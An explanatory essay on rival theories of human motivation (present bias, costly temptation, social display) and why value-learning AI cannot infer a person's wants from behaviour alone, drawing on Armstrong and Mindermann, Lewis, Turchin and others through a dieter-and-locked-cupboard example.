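# Rival theories of human motivation: whether they can be told apart, and what an AI would learn from each

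## One set of choices, several explanations

A theory of motivation explains what moves people to act and how that produces their behaviour. Psychologists and economists have proposed many. In some, people have a single set of preferences that biases obscure; in others, they have competing drives, follow learned rules, or want to look good to other people. Several of these are *nearly consistent theories*, meaning they fit the known behaviour about equally well, though none fits it perfectly.

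The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. A system that learns what a person wants by watching her needs some theory of motivation, even if its designers never wrote one down. When two theories fit her behaviour but imply different wants, the system's conclusion depends on which theory its designers assumed.

### The cake and the cupboard

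Every morning, a woman asks the people she lives with to lock the cake away. She eats fruit on evenings when someone has locked it away and cake when nobody has. Suppose the fruit brings her 2 units of benefit immediately and 8 later through better health, while the cake brings 8 immediately and none later. Suppose an AI assistant runs the kitchen and has a year of these mornings and evenings on record. It can lock the cake away, leave it out and remind her of her diet at dinner time, or do nothing.

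An economist would probably reach first for present bias. People with present bias mark down everything that isn't happening now, by an extra factor on top of any ordinary discounting for delay. The economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used this formula for a person's total benefit as she sees it at time t:

U(t) = u(t) + βδ·u(t+1) + βδ²·u(t+2) + …

The u terms are the benefits she enjoys in each period, δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β is an extra discount applied once to everything after the present. If δ is 1 and β is one half, then in the evening the fruit scores 2 plus half of 8, which is 6, and the cake scores 8, so she eats the cake. In the morning both meals still lie ahead, so all their benefits are halved, and the fruit scores 5 and the cake 4. She therefore wants to eat the fruit that evening, but she foresees that she won't, so she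 asks for the lock. Laibson models such a person as a series of selves who play a game against one another. His original subject was saving, where pensions, houses and other assets that are hard to turn quickly into cash serve as the lock. By Laibson's count, these made up more than two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offer a different account of the same sort of behaviour. Their own example is a diner who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning and craves a hamburger by noon. Her preferences never change between the two times. But a hamburger within reach pulls at her, and resisting the pull is unpleasant. They write the value of a menu A as

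U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y ranging over the items in A.

Here u ranks the meals as the woman with the cake would if she could commit in advance, and v measures how strongly each one tempts her. Let u be 10 for fruit and 8 for cake, and let v be 0 for fruit and 4 for cake. If the menu holds only fruit, she gets 10. If it holds both, she chooses the cake because its sum of u and v is larger, at 12 against 10. She ends up with that sum minus the strongest temptation on the menu, 4, which leaves 8. Eating the fruit with the cake available would leave her with 10 minus 4, or 6. She therefore eats the cake when both are available, but in the morning she asks for the lock because she would get 10 if fruit were the only option.

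In this model, an extra option can make the chooser worse off. In the standard theory, adding a worse item to a menu does no harm, because the chooser can still pick the best one. Gul and Pesendorfer replace that principle with a weaker one, Set Betweenness: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. They prove that a formula of the kind above describes a person's ranking of menus exactly when the ranking satisfies Set Betweenness and three standard conditions: she can rank all menus consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and mixing each of two menus with the same third menu never reverses their order.

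The woman may simply like cake and make her request to impress others. *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2019) reports two writers who hold similar views about declared values in general. The economist Robin Hanson holds that most declared values are rationalisations, which make people look acceptable and hide a main motive of raising their own status, and that people tend to believe their own rationalisations. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that declared preferences are in many cases social signalling. On this display theory, the woman mentions the 8 units of later health when she talks about fruit, but they don't motivate her. Her request earns her the good opinion of whoever hears it. If someone takes it literally, she gets fruit, worth 2, instead of the cake she prefers.

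The table shows her benefit under each theory if the reminder gets her to eat the fruit without weakening the pull of the cake.

| Theory | Do nothing | Lock the cupboard | Remind her, cake still out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias (later benefits counted in full) | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Costly temptation | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Display | 8 | 2 | 2 |

An assistant could draw different conclusions from the same year of records, depending on its theory. With the present-bias theory, it could use either the lock or the reminder. But if the woman finds temptation itself unpleasant, the reminder leaves her worse off than if the assistant had done nothing, even though she eats exactly the food she asked for help in eating. On the display theory, it would be considerate to let others hear her ask and then leave the cupboard open.

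The top row counts the later 8 in full, which is how the woman ranks the meals in the morning. In the evening she ranks them the other way, at 6 and 8, and by that ranking the lock makes her worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer use this point against models of changing preferences, which go back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. If a person is a series of selves who disagree, taking an option away can never be a clear-cut improvement, because one of the selves wanted it. In their own model she has one set of preferences throughout and is plainly better off without the cake. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) lists the right standard of welfare for choices over time among the field's open questions. Calling the lock "help" under present bias means favouring her morning ranking over her evening one, a judgement that can't be inferred from her behaviour.

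### How many theories fit

More data of the right kind could separate some of these accounts. If the pull of the cake fell from 4 to 1, resisting would leave her at 9 and giving in at 8, so she would resist. A locked cupboard would still give her 10, so she would still want the lock. Under present bias with β at 0.8, the fruit scores 8.4 in the evening against 8 for the cake, so she would eat the fruit anyway and have no reason to want the lock. If someone pays to remove a temptation she would have resisted, that is therefore evidence for costly temptation. But the woman in the example always gives in, so her record contains no such case. Gul and Pesendorfer note that when resistance is prohibitively costly, their model has the same implications for behaviour as Strotz's.

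There are other candidates too. Ericson and Laibson use the term *present-focused preferences* for a class of models in which people are more likely to choose an immediate pleasure now than they would be if every consequence were delayed by the same amount. The class includes present bias and temptation, as well as models in which a short-sighted self and a planning self interact, people misjudge time or forecast the future badly, or people reasonably doubt that a promised later reward will arrive. Ericson and Laibson chose "focus" because "bias" would prejudge the behaviour as a mistake. They sort the models by whether a person's preferences stay consistent over time and whether she wants to restrict her own future choices, and they find models for all four combinations. The morning request should rule out the half of the class in which nobody wants restrictions, but only if the request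 is sincere, which the display theory denies.

Even the exact shape of the discounting remains in dispute. Laibson's β and δ approximate a hyperbola, the smoother curve that the psychologist George Ainslie and others had used to describe how animals and people discount delayed rewards. Ainslie (2012), writing on "eyes open" self-control, objects that the simplified version has difficulty explaining how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. The pure hyperbola can account for this, but Ainslie grants that it no longer lets one derive a unique prediction of a person's choice from her prior incentives. That makes it harder to pick a theory by fit, since a theory that permits more behaviour will fit more records.

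### Terms from AI research

The kitchen problem is easier to state in AI researchers' terms. A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. The woman's policy is to ask for the lock in the morning, then eat cake if she can get it and fruit if she can't. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, representing how much the agent wants it. A *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's biases and limits. Present bias explains the woman's policy by combining a reward function that favours fruit with a planner that halves the value of future rewards. Display explains the same policy with a reward function that favours cake and a good reputation, and a planner that works rather well.

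Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI systems, starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. To do this, a system needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. The simplest is that people do what is best for them, with occasional slips. A system with that model would infer from the evenings that the woman prefers cake, and would then have to treat 365 morning requests as slips or infer that she likes locked doors. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the researcher Can Eren Sezener, who says most such methods assume that the environment doesn't change and the agent can fully observe it, that the reward function doesn't change either, and that behaviour is at or near the best possible. Sezener found these assumptions reasonable for tasks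 like teaching a machine to grasp an object, but unrealistic for high-level human values.

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how people really behave. A quantity is *unidentifiable* from a given kind of data if no amount of that data would be enough to determine it. A *normative assumption* specifies what counts as a person's real want or as a mistake, such as treating their morning preference as real and their evening preference as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot supply this assumption.

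Inference from behaviour is only one way of *uploading preferences*, that is, getting what a person wants into an AI. Designers can also have the system ask the woman what she wants, or copy her responses. Asking doesn't avoid the problem, because the display theory calls her answer at breakfast into question. Copying doesn't obviously avoid it either, because a perfect copy of her would ask for the lock in the morning and eat the cake at night.

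Another question is which part of her motivation should count, since the answer may change which dinner she should have. Her evening craving is a *desire*, a felt pull toward something, like hunger, lust, fear or the wish for status. Her diet is a *rule*, a standard that a person holds or follows, like a promise, a law or a moral norm. Her *considered approval* is what she would endorse on reflection, including whether she approves of her own craving.

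### The psychologists' theories

Psychology has its own families of theory, and these differ over far more than discounting. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, follow them from Darwin onward. In the drive theory of Clark Hull, four bodily needs (food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain) create states of arousal, and animals repeat whatever has reduced them. B. F. Skinner left inner states out altogether: a reinforcement is any outside event that makes a behaviour more frequent, and an animal does what earlier reinforcement has shaped it to do, with no goal required. Later theorists put goals back. For Julian Rotter, and for the expectancy-value theories that followed, people act when they expect an action to succeed and value the result. Another family posits psychological needs that people are born with, which in Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination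 theory are autonomy, competence and a sense of belonging. Evolutionary psychologists look for motives that natural selection built. And a very old family divides the mind into parts. Ericson and Laibson trace it to Plato's charioteer, who drives one noble horse and one unruly one; Shefrin (2025) sets the "planner" and "doer" of an economic model by Thaler and Shefrin beside the slow and fast thinking of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. (Thaler and Shefrin's planner is the far-sighted part of a person, which has nothing to do with the AI researchers' use of the word.)

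Each family of theories can explain the cake. A follower of Hull would point to the woman's hunger in the evening. A follower of Skinner would point to the praise she got for earlier requests and the sugar she got from earlier cakes. A self-determination theorist would ask whether she is dieting by her own choice or because someone else demands it.

Evidence has narrowed the range of viable theories to some extent. Ryan and colleagues recount a 1930 experiment in which Nissen's rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a part of a maze they had never seen. Hull's theory had no clear explanation for this, because the crossing raised arousal and nobody had ever paired the new space with food. Defenders responded by adding more drives, such as drives to explore, to handle objects and to avoid boredom. Ryan and colleagues call these additions ad hoc, since the new drives corresponded to no bodily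 deficit and reduced no known drive. They regard the whole history as progress in ideas that came largely from experiments. Ryan founded self-determination theory with Deci, so it is not surprising that this history leads toward it. Still, the rats' behavior is a real difficulty for Hull's theory. The experiments did not settle on one family of theories, and theories of expectancy, psychological need and evolved motive all have active researchers today.

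### How the question came to AI alignment

Alignment researchers inherited this confusion when they began to plan systems that would learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm surveyed the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and the neuroscience of choice to support the claim that human values are complex and hard to specify. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala complained that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, so designers of value-learning systems cannot say what the systems should learn. He offered a definition based on how the brain learns from reward.

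In 2019, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger catalogued such proposals from 22 authors, some with several theories each, and arranged the theories along two axes. The first is how complex a description of human values has to be. In the simplest theories, people have two drives, survival and reproduction, or want only pleasure. In the most complex, values are a vast table linking every concept a person has to the rewards attached to it. The second axis runs from inner to behavioural. Inner theories hold that values exist somewhere in the brain, whatever method one uses to learn them. If values appear only in what people do, choose or approve, as in behavioural theories, the theory is hard to separate from the method of extracting them.

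The listed proposals differ widely. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay start from seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Turchin and Denkenberger like the idea of learning a starting point from animals, but ask why the animals should be mammals rather than apes or vertebrates. Sezener treats values as a reward function of any complexity and would search for the simplest pair of programs, one for the reward and one for the agent, that reproduces a person's behaviour. Paul Christiano replaces values with approval. His system estimates how a person would rate each possible action after long consideration and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

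Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that many of these theories are internally consistent but not very compatible with one another. They argue that consistency, experimental support and a large literature cannot identify the correct theory, because a rival may have all three. Turchin directed this argument at Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher with a detailed plan for building a usable set of preferences from a person's many partial and conflicting ones. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis, and the AI does most of the inferring. Turchin objected that one of those assumptions is a model of the mind. Armstrong's plan suits a mind with a conscious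 and an unconscious part, but a Freudian would start from three parts and might get different preferences from the same person. Turchin did not endorse the Freudian model, but argued that researchers should treat the model of the mind as an independent variable that they set openly, support with psychology and neuroscience, and test, because a theory's internal consistency is no evidence that it is a good one.

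For the kitchen assistant, this would mean working out the woman's preferences three times, once under each theory, and comparing the results. That comparison seems more informative than the number of theories. An assistant that only locks cupboards can ignore the difference between present bias and costly temptation, but the difference begins to matter when the assistant can also give reminders. A catalogue of 22 authors shows that researchers disagree about what values are, but not how often the disagreement would change what a system does.

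Researchers have responded to the problem in four ways. Some hold that behaviour alone cannot decide between the theories, however much of it a system observes. Others, including Turchin, doubt that there is any single set of values to find. A third group expects studies of the brain to settle the question, because the rival theories posit different mechanisms there. A fourth thinks that an adequate theory is enough, or that no theory is needed. Armstrong, for example, replied to Turchin by asking whether either model of the mind would go dramatically wrong.

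Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether experiments have in practice separated the rival theories, and whether preferences inferred from a nearly correct theory are nearly correct or badly wrong. Another part is about whether a person's desires, her rules or her considered approval should count as what she wants. AI systems have also now been trained on very large numbers of human choices, and researchers can directly examine what those systems have learned from them.

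## The view that behaviour alone cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even ten years of records would not show the assistant what the woman wants. Nor, they argue, would a complete list of what she would do in every situation she could face. Part of their argument is a proof and part is informal, and most of the dispute concerns the informal part.

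### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1 and p is a planner that turns R into the person's policy, π. They assume that an observer sees only π but knows it perfectly, so watching the person further would add nothing. A pair is *compatible* with the person's policy if p(R) = π.

Their Theorem 1 holds that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π. An observer can therefore say that the woman loves fruit, hates fruit or loves locked doors, and explain her behaviour equally well in each case by choosing a suitable planner.

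Counting planners in a very small case suggests that behaviour is uninformative even when planners that use their input are included. Suppose the woman faces only two situations. In the morning she can ask for the lock or keep quiet, and in the evening, with the cake in reach, she can eat cake or fruit. That makes four possible policies. If a reward function only ranks the two actions in each situation, there are also four reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. For each reward function, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of these planners produce her actual policy, which is to ask and then eat cake, because the output is fixed for that reward function and free for the other three. An observer who gives all 256 planners equal weight will therefore be exactly as unsure of her wants after watching her as before.

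In general, the probability of her policy π given her wants R is a sum over planners p, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p). Nobody can compute it without P(p), a prior opinion about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

They then build three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person, and call them degenerate. In the two-situation kitchen, the pairs look like this.

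| Pair | Ask / keep quiet | Cake / fruit | How the planner chooses | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores the reward; always asks, then eats cake | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she did | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the action with the higher immediate reward | Keep her asking in the morning and eating cake at night |
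| Anti-greedy planner, that reward negated | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the action with the lower immediate reward | Stop her asking and get her to eat fruit |

All three planners predict her behaviour perfectly. She has habits but no wants under the indifferent planner, makes no mistakes under the greedy planner, and makes only mistakes under the anti-greedy planner.

Opposite wants can also plausibly explain the same act. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She may want the money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. In that hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Her play in other hands would normally reveal her motive, but Armstrong and Mindermann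 point out that inferring it this way already assumes a great deal about how people work.

In machine learning, the *regret* of a policy is how much worse it does, by a given reward function, than the best available policy. Whatever policy an AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. The observer cannot rule that reward function out, because every reward function is compatible with what the observer saw. Suppose the assistant chooses for the woman once in each of her two situations. At worst, each action it takes scores −1 where the alternative scores 1, so its regret is 4. If it tosses a fair coin each time, its expected regret is never more than 2, and no other method guarantees less. Without assumptions about her planner, the assistant can't use the records to improve on that guarantee.

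Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. A NeurIPS referee of their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought the earlier theorem had needed little work to adapt, and advised emphasising the claims about simplicity, which were new.

### More experiments

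Researchers knew from the start that inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, noted that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. The first is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change what an agent should do. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, create the same incentives as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. No experiment can rule out a completely flat reward function either, since an agent who cares about nothing may do anything. The second kind matters, and it arises when reward functions differ in ways that one environment doesn't reveal, just as watching someone choose between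 cake and fruit for a year shows nothing about how much they like cheese. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can put the agent into any environment needs only a small number of environments to remove this second kind of ambiguity.

Their agent always acts optimally. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a similar result for an agent whose choices are random in a known way. Observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover its reward up to a constant.

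In both cases the experimenter knows the planner, and only R is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises because the planner is also unknown. Experiments don't reduce it, because π already specifies what the woman would do in any environment an experimenter might arrange.

Particular theories can still be tested. If someone pays to remove a temptation she would have resisted, that is evidence for costly temptation over present bias, because each theory specifies its own planner. An experiment can refute a reward function combined with a particular planner, but not the reward function alone, because some other planner will always make it fit the behaviour.

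### Simpler explanations

Scientists often find that many theories fit the data, and they choose the simplest, a practice called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a thing. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a list of a million rolls of a fair die almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

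A program that prints the simplest pair compatible with the woman's policy needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, to print the policy itself. Her policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than that pair. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. Every degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions more complex than the simplest pair, so we can't expect Occam's razor to rule them out.

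Their other result is that a sensible pair of planner and reward function has a negated counterpart that is about as complex and produces the same policy. The counterpart reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner reverses the signs back before proceeding as the original does. Under present bias, the fruit was worth 2 now and 8 later, and the cake 8 now. If these rewards are negated and the planner flips them back before it halves the future ones, the woman still asks for the lock in the morning and eats the cake at night. But an assistant that served the negated rewards would rank the cake, at −8, above the fruit, at −10, and no dinner at all, at 0, above both.

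How large a difference "slightly" and "about" allow depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every rival takes pages. Any two languages assign complexities that differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations they use (negating, applying a planner, picking a maximum) add at most a small amount c to a program's length. They admit that defining "reasonable" is an old open problem. The NeurIPS referee who praised the simplicity argument complained that the corresponding constant in the submitted draft might be large, in which case a vast number of pairs would count as "among the simplest".

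The size of the constant also matters when simplicity is turned into probability. A standard method halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of program. Ten extra bits then reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand, so two pairs of similar complexity may have very different probabilities. This favours the sensible pair if it is the shorter one, but the proof doesn't establish which is shorter, and the answer may change with the programming language.

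Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. A penalty on slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every action it compares. But a planner that can read the reward function's program can recognise that it runs the policy, and then run the policy only once. A limit on the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and a limit on the planner alone favours the greedy pair. If planner and reward must be equally complex, an observer can explain the woman's mornings with the indifferent planner and her evenings with the greedy one. Machine-learning engineers use many other penalties on complexity, and an editor's note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* says that the proof does not clearly generalise to them, though it calls the argument suggestive.

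### What remains a conjecture

So far we know only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair is not, but they cannot prove it because they have no formal definition of "sensible". They mean a pair that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational, and formally defining that would more or less solve the problem.

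They give three reasons. First, a sensible pair must specify how strong each bias is, in every situation, for this particular person. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person over time, so a sensible pair must contain many choices that her behaviour does not determine. Third, thinkers have searched for thousands of years for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, and have not found one.

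This argument has a gap. The sensible pair's complexity matters only if it exceeds that of the shortest program for her behaviour, which must itself be long, since a human brain produces that behaviour. The shortest program may work by way of her actual wants and biases. If so, every degenerate pair, being built from her policy, would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. The proofs are consistent with this. Armstrong answers that a sensible pair contains something the policy lacks, a measure of how far she falls short of her own wants in each situation. This measure is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since two of them have no shortfall anywhere and the anti-greedy one has the same shortfall at every step. For a sensible pair it is a huge and irregular table, which adds length unless there is some easy way to compute it from the policy. Nobody has found such a way, which seems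 like decent evidence that there isn't one, but no more than that, given how few people have looked for one in these terms.

Another objection is that the same argument would show that Occam's razor fails in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws together with starting conditions, and one could always replace these with an empty start and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. But a physicist who only wants predictions doesn't need to divide the explanation correctly, and neither does someone who only wants to predict the woman's dinner. The division matters when an assistant takes R on its own and tries to get her more of it, because two pairs that agree on every prediction can lead the assistant to recommend opposite dinners.

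### Ruling out the absurd

Degenerate pairs are easy to reject one at a time. In the comments under Armstrong's post, a reader describes going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich, although he could also have stabbed himself. Any interpretation on which he wanted to stab himself can be rejected. The reader thought that a modest number of such obvious constraints, checked against a large set of cases, would rule out most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong agreed that one bit of information is enough to reject any particular reward function. But he expected a great many others to survive, most of them simpler than the right one, so anyone who kept adding constraints would end up writing the right reward function by hand. Neither of them showed how many constraints would be needed, and the theorem's practical importance depends on that number.

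They do agree that constraints have to come from somewhere. People constantly interpret one another, and their interpretations often match, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These are the normative assumptions discussed in the previous section.

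The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, had already tried to write such assumptions down. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charge on each particle and what Karl would do in other circumstances, and who has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposes six principles to guide the work:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by the interpreter's own lights, with allowance for his different evidence and upbringing.
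- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** He and the people he talks to generally try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity.** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation.** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
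- **Triangle.** His beliefs and desires are the same whether he states them in his language or the interpreter states them in hers.

Charity and Rationalization constrain wants most directly, and together they rule out all three degenerate pairs. Rationalization excludes the zero-reward pair, because it gives the woman no reason to prefer one dinner to another, and the anti-greedy pair, because it has her always acting against her reasons. The greedy pair satisfies Rationalization perfectly, since everything she does is the best thing she could have done, but it fails Charity. Lewis requires shared basic values that would yield roughly the interpreter's desires given the interpreter's beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given Karl's beliefs, but no interpreter has a basic desire to do whatever this particular woman happened to do.

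The theories that psychologists and economists actually defend fare better. Present bias, costly temptation and display all attribute to the woman wants that most interpreters recognise in themselves, and all give her reasons for what she does. Truthfulness and Manifestation favour taking her at her word when she says she wants fruit, which counts somewhat against display, but both principles allow for people with a motive to mislead. Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly and that different compromises give different answers. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and a dieter who asks for a lock is arguably in the same position. But he would not accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants. If anyone proved that possible, he wrote, it would show only that "we have not yet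 found all the constraints."

Lewis insists that his principles come only from common sense. Esoteric scientific findings "must be kept out, on pain of changing the subject", because the words "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from ordinary people's platitudes about them. He therefore differs from Turchin, who wanted psychology and neuroscience to supply the model of the mind. He also differs from Armstrong on what an assumption is. For Armstrong, the greedy pair is a rival account of her wants that behaviour can't rule out, so an extra premise has to, whereas for Lewis, a reward function that breaks the principles badly enough isn't an account of anyone's wants at all. A programmer would have to put the principles into the machine on either view.

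Charity also needs an interpreter who resembles the person. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis regretted having stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Armstrong's post describes a machine that has no kind to appeal to. It presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, and from then on it presses another. The outsider may have coerced the machine, freed it from an annoying obligation, or changed what it enjoys, and the machine's complete program is consistent with all three. The same ambiguity arises with people. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then sees them buy the product may conclude that they really like it.

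### Examples with labels

People learn what a doorknob is by seeing some doorknobs and being told the word, not from a list of principles, and the concept they get is rough, with unclear cases at the edges. Perhaps a machine could learn "wants" in the same way, from many pieces of behaviour that people have labelled "she wants a walk" or "he wants to be accepted". The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an observer with no labels. Armstrong objects that doorknobs exist in the world, while motives are interpretations that observers place on an agent. That doesn't stop the method from working, but it means the labels contain the interpretation.

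Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, tested a method of this type. They trained a neural network on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it, to predict the reward without an explicit model of the planner. They proved that, with enough data and a network able to represent the answer, such a method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows. This requires that the behaviour it is later applied to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

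For the main experiments they used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately bad. In one set, the arm only reached toward the goal when it should have picked up an object and carried it there. The system inferred rewards from these demonstrations, and a new policy trained on those rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In another set, on a simpler reaching task, the arm went to a point offset from the goal, in the extreme case to the goal's mirror image. The system still did well as long as the error was systematic enough to correct. A demonstrator that reliably heads for the opposite of the goal is much like an anti-rational planner, and the labels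 were enough for the system to tell the goal from its opposite.

Schwarzer and colleagues could label their data because they had set the goals themselves in a simulator. They call extending the method to estimated rewards an important open problem, and people's rewards always have to be estimated. A labeller who believes in present bias will mark the evenings when the woman eats cake as "wants fruit", while one who believes in display will mark them as "wants cake". The network will learn whichever label it is given. Other researchers have measured people's errors at tasks where the goal is not in dispute, such as driving without hitting obstacles. That avoids the disagreement over labels, but it assumes that a person makes the same kinds of errors when choosing dinner as when driving.

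### Regret as a sign of real wants

Armstrong has proposed using regret in the everyday sense, a marker that people already apply to themselves. They often feel it when things turn out differently from what they wanted. A designer could adopt the normative assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function, and reject every pair that conflicts with this assumption.

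In Armstrong's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. Under the regret assumption, she values the sword more. The assumption still allows one odd interpretation, that she wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but is so bad at pursuing her aims that she blurts out the truth. Ruling this out requires watching her over many choices. If she also tries to get the sword beforehand, the simplest account consistent with the assumption is that she is fairly rational and likes swords. Simplicity alone was not enough to choose between the pairs, but it helps once an assumption is added.

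Expressions of regret aren't always sincere, just as people may tell a beloved aunt that they adore her present when they don't. The assumption therefore needs a description of when to trust what people express, and that description may be as long and complicated as the theory of bias that the assumption was meant to replace. Armstrong also warns that a system relying on regret alone could end up merely minimising regret.

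If the woman says the next morning that she is sorry about the cake, her regret would do little to show which theory is right, because each can explain it. On the present-bias theory, she regrets eating it. If resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, eating the cake was her best option once it was within reach, and she regrets that nobody locked the cupboard. On the display theory, her apology is meant for the same audience as her request. One could ask her what she regrets. Armstrong suggests this kind of question, and assumes that people answer it correctly. The woman herself would then be supplying the assumption needed to interpret her behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

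## The view that there is no single set of values to find

If people rate their own values differently when someone changes the order of the questions, they may not have definite values to measure. Turchin drew roughly this conclusion after cataloguing the rival theories with Denkenberger. He holds that "human values" are a useful way of describing people, but that no single thing in a person's head corresponds to the description. Present bias, costly temptation and display could then all fit the woman's year of dinners, because each is a different summary of the many influences on her rather than the one true cause of what she does.

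Turchin compares values to a mountain with several summits, which a mapmaker may count as one, two or three mountains, depending on how much detail the map shows. A program with a reward function written into its code is different, because everyone who reads the code will find the same function. He doesn't think descriptions of people are arbitrary, since what a person says she prefers is a fact about her, at least at that moment. But he doubts that there is a deeper layer of "true values" from which her statements, feelings and actions all come.

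### Turchin's case

A researcher could look for a person's values in her speech, private thoughts, emotional reactions, behaviour or brain. Turchin argues that these sources may disagree. People edit what they tell others, and to some extent what they tell themselves. Emotional reactions overstate the wants a person is fighting and understate the ones she has reasoned her way to. Behaviour also reflects habit, mood and accident. The woman says she wants fruit, eats cake, and probably looks happier with the cake. An assistant could combine these signals, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and it couldn't learn that from the signals themselves.

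Opposed wants can also cancel out. Someone who longs for a dress but dreads the expense may walk past the shop, just like someone who doesn't care about dresses. An observer who sees only this can't tell two strong wants from none. The two people would behave differently if the price halved, and a full policy in the earlier sense would include that difference, which weakens the argument. But a real assistant never sees a full policy, and it may change the price itself without knowing how each person will respond.

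Turchin's third argument is that nobody can cleanly separate values from beliefs, habits and biases. For example, "I like poetry" sounds like a value, but it leaves open whether the speaker reads or writes poems, prefers Homer or Byron, or would ever go to a poetry reading. To fill in those details, one must add her memories, her habits and her ideas about what poetry is, and Turchin sees no natural place to stop short of describing her whole mind. Turchin seems right that the boundary is blurred, but that doesn't rule out a real difference between values and the rest of the mind.

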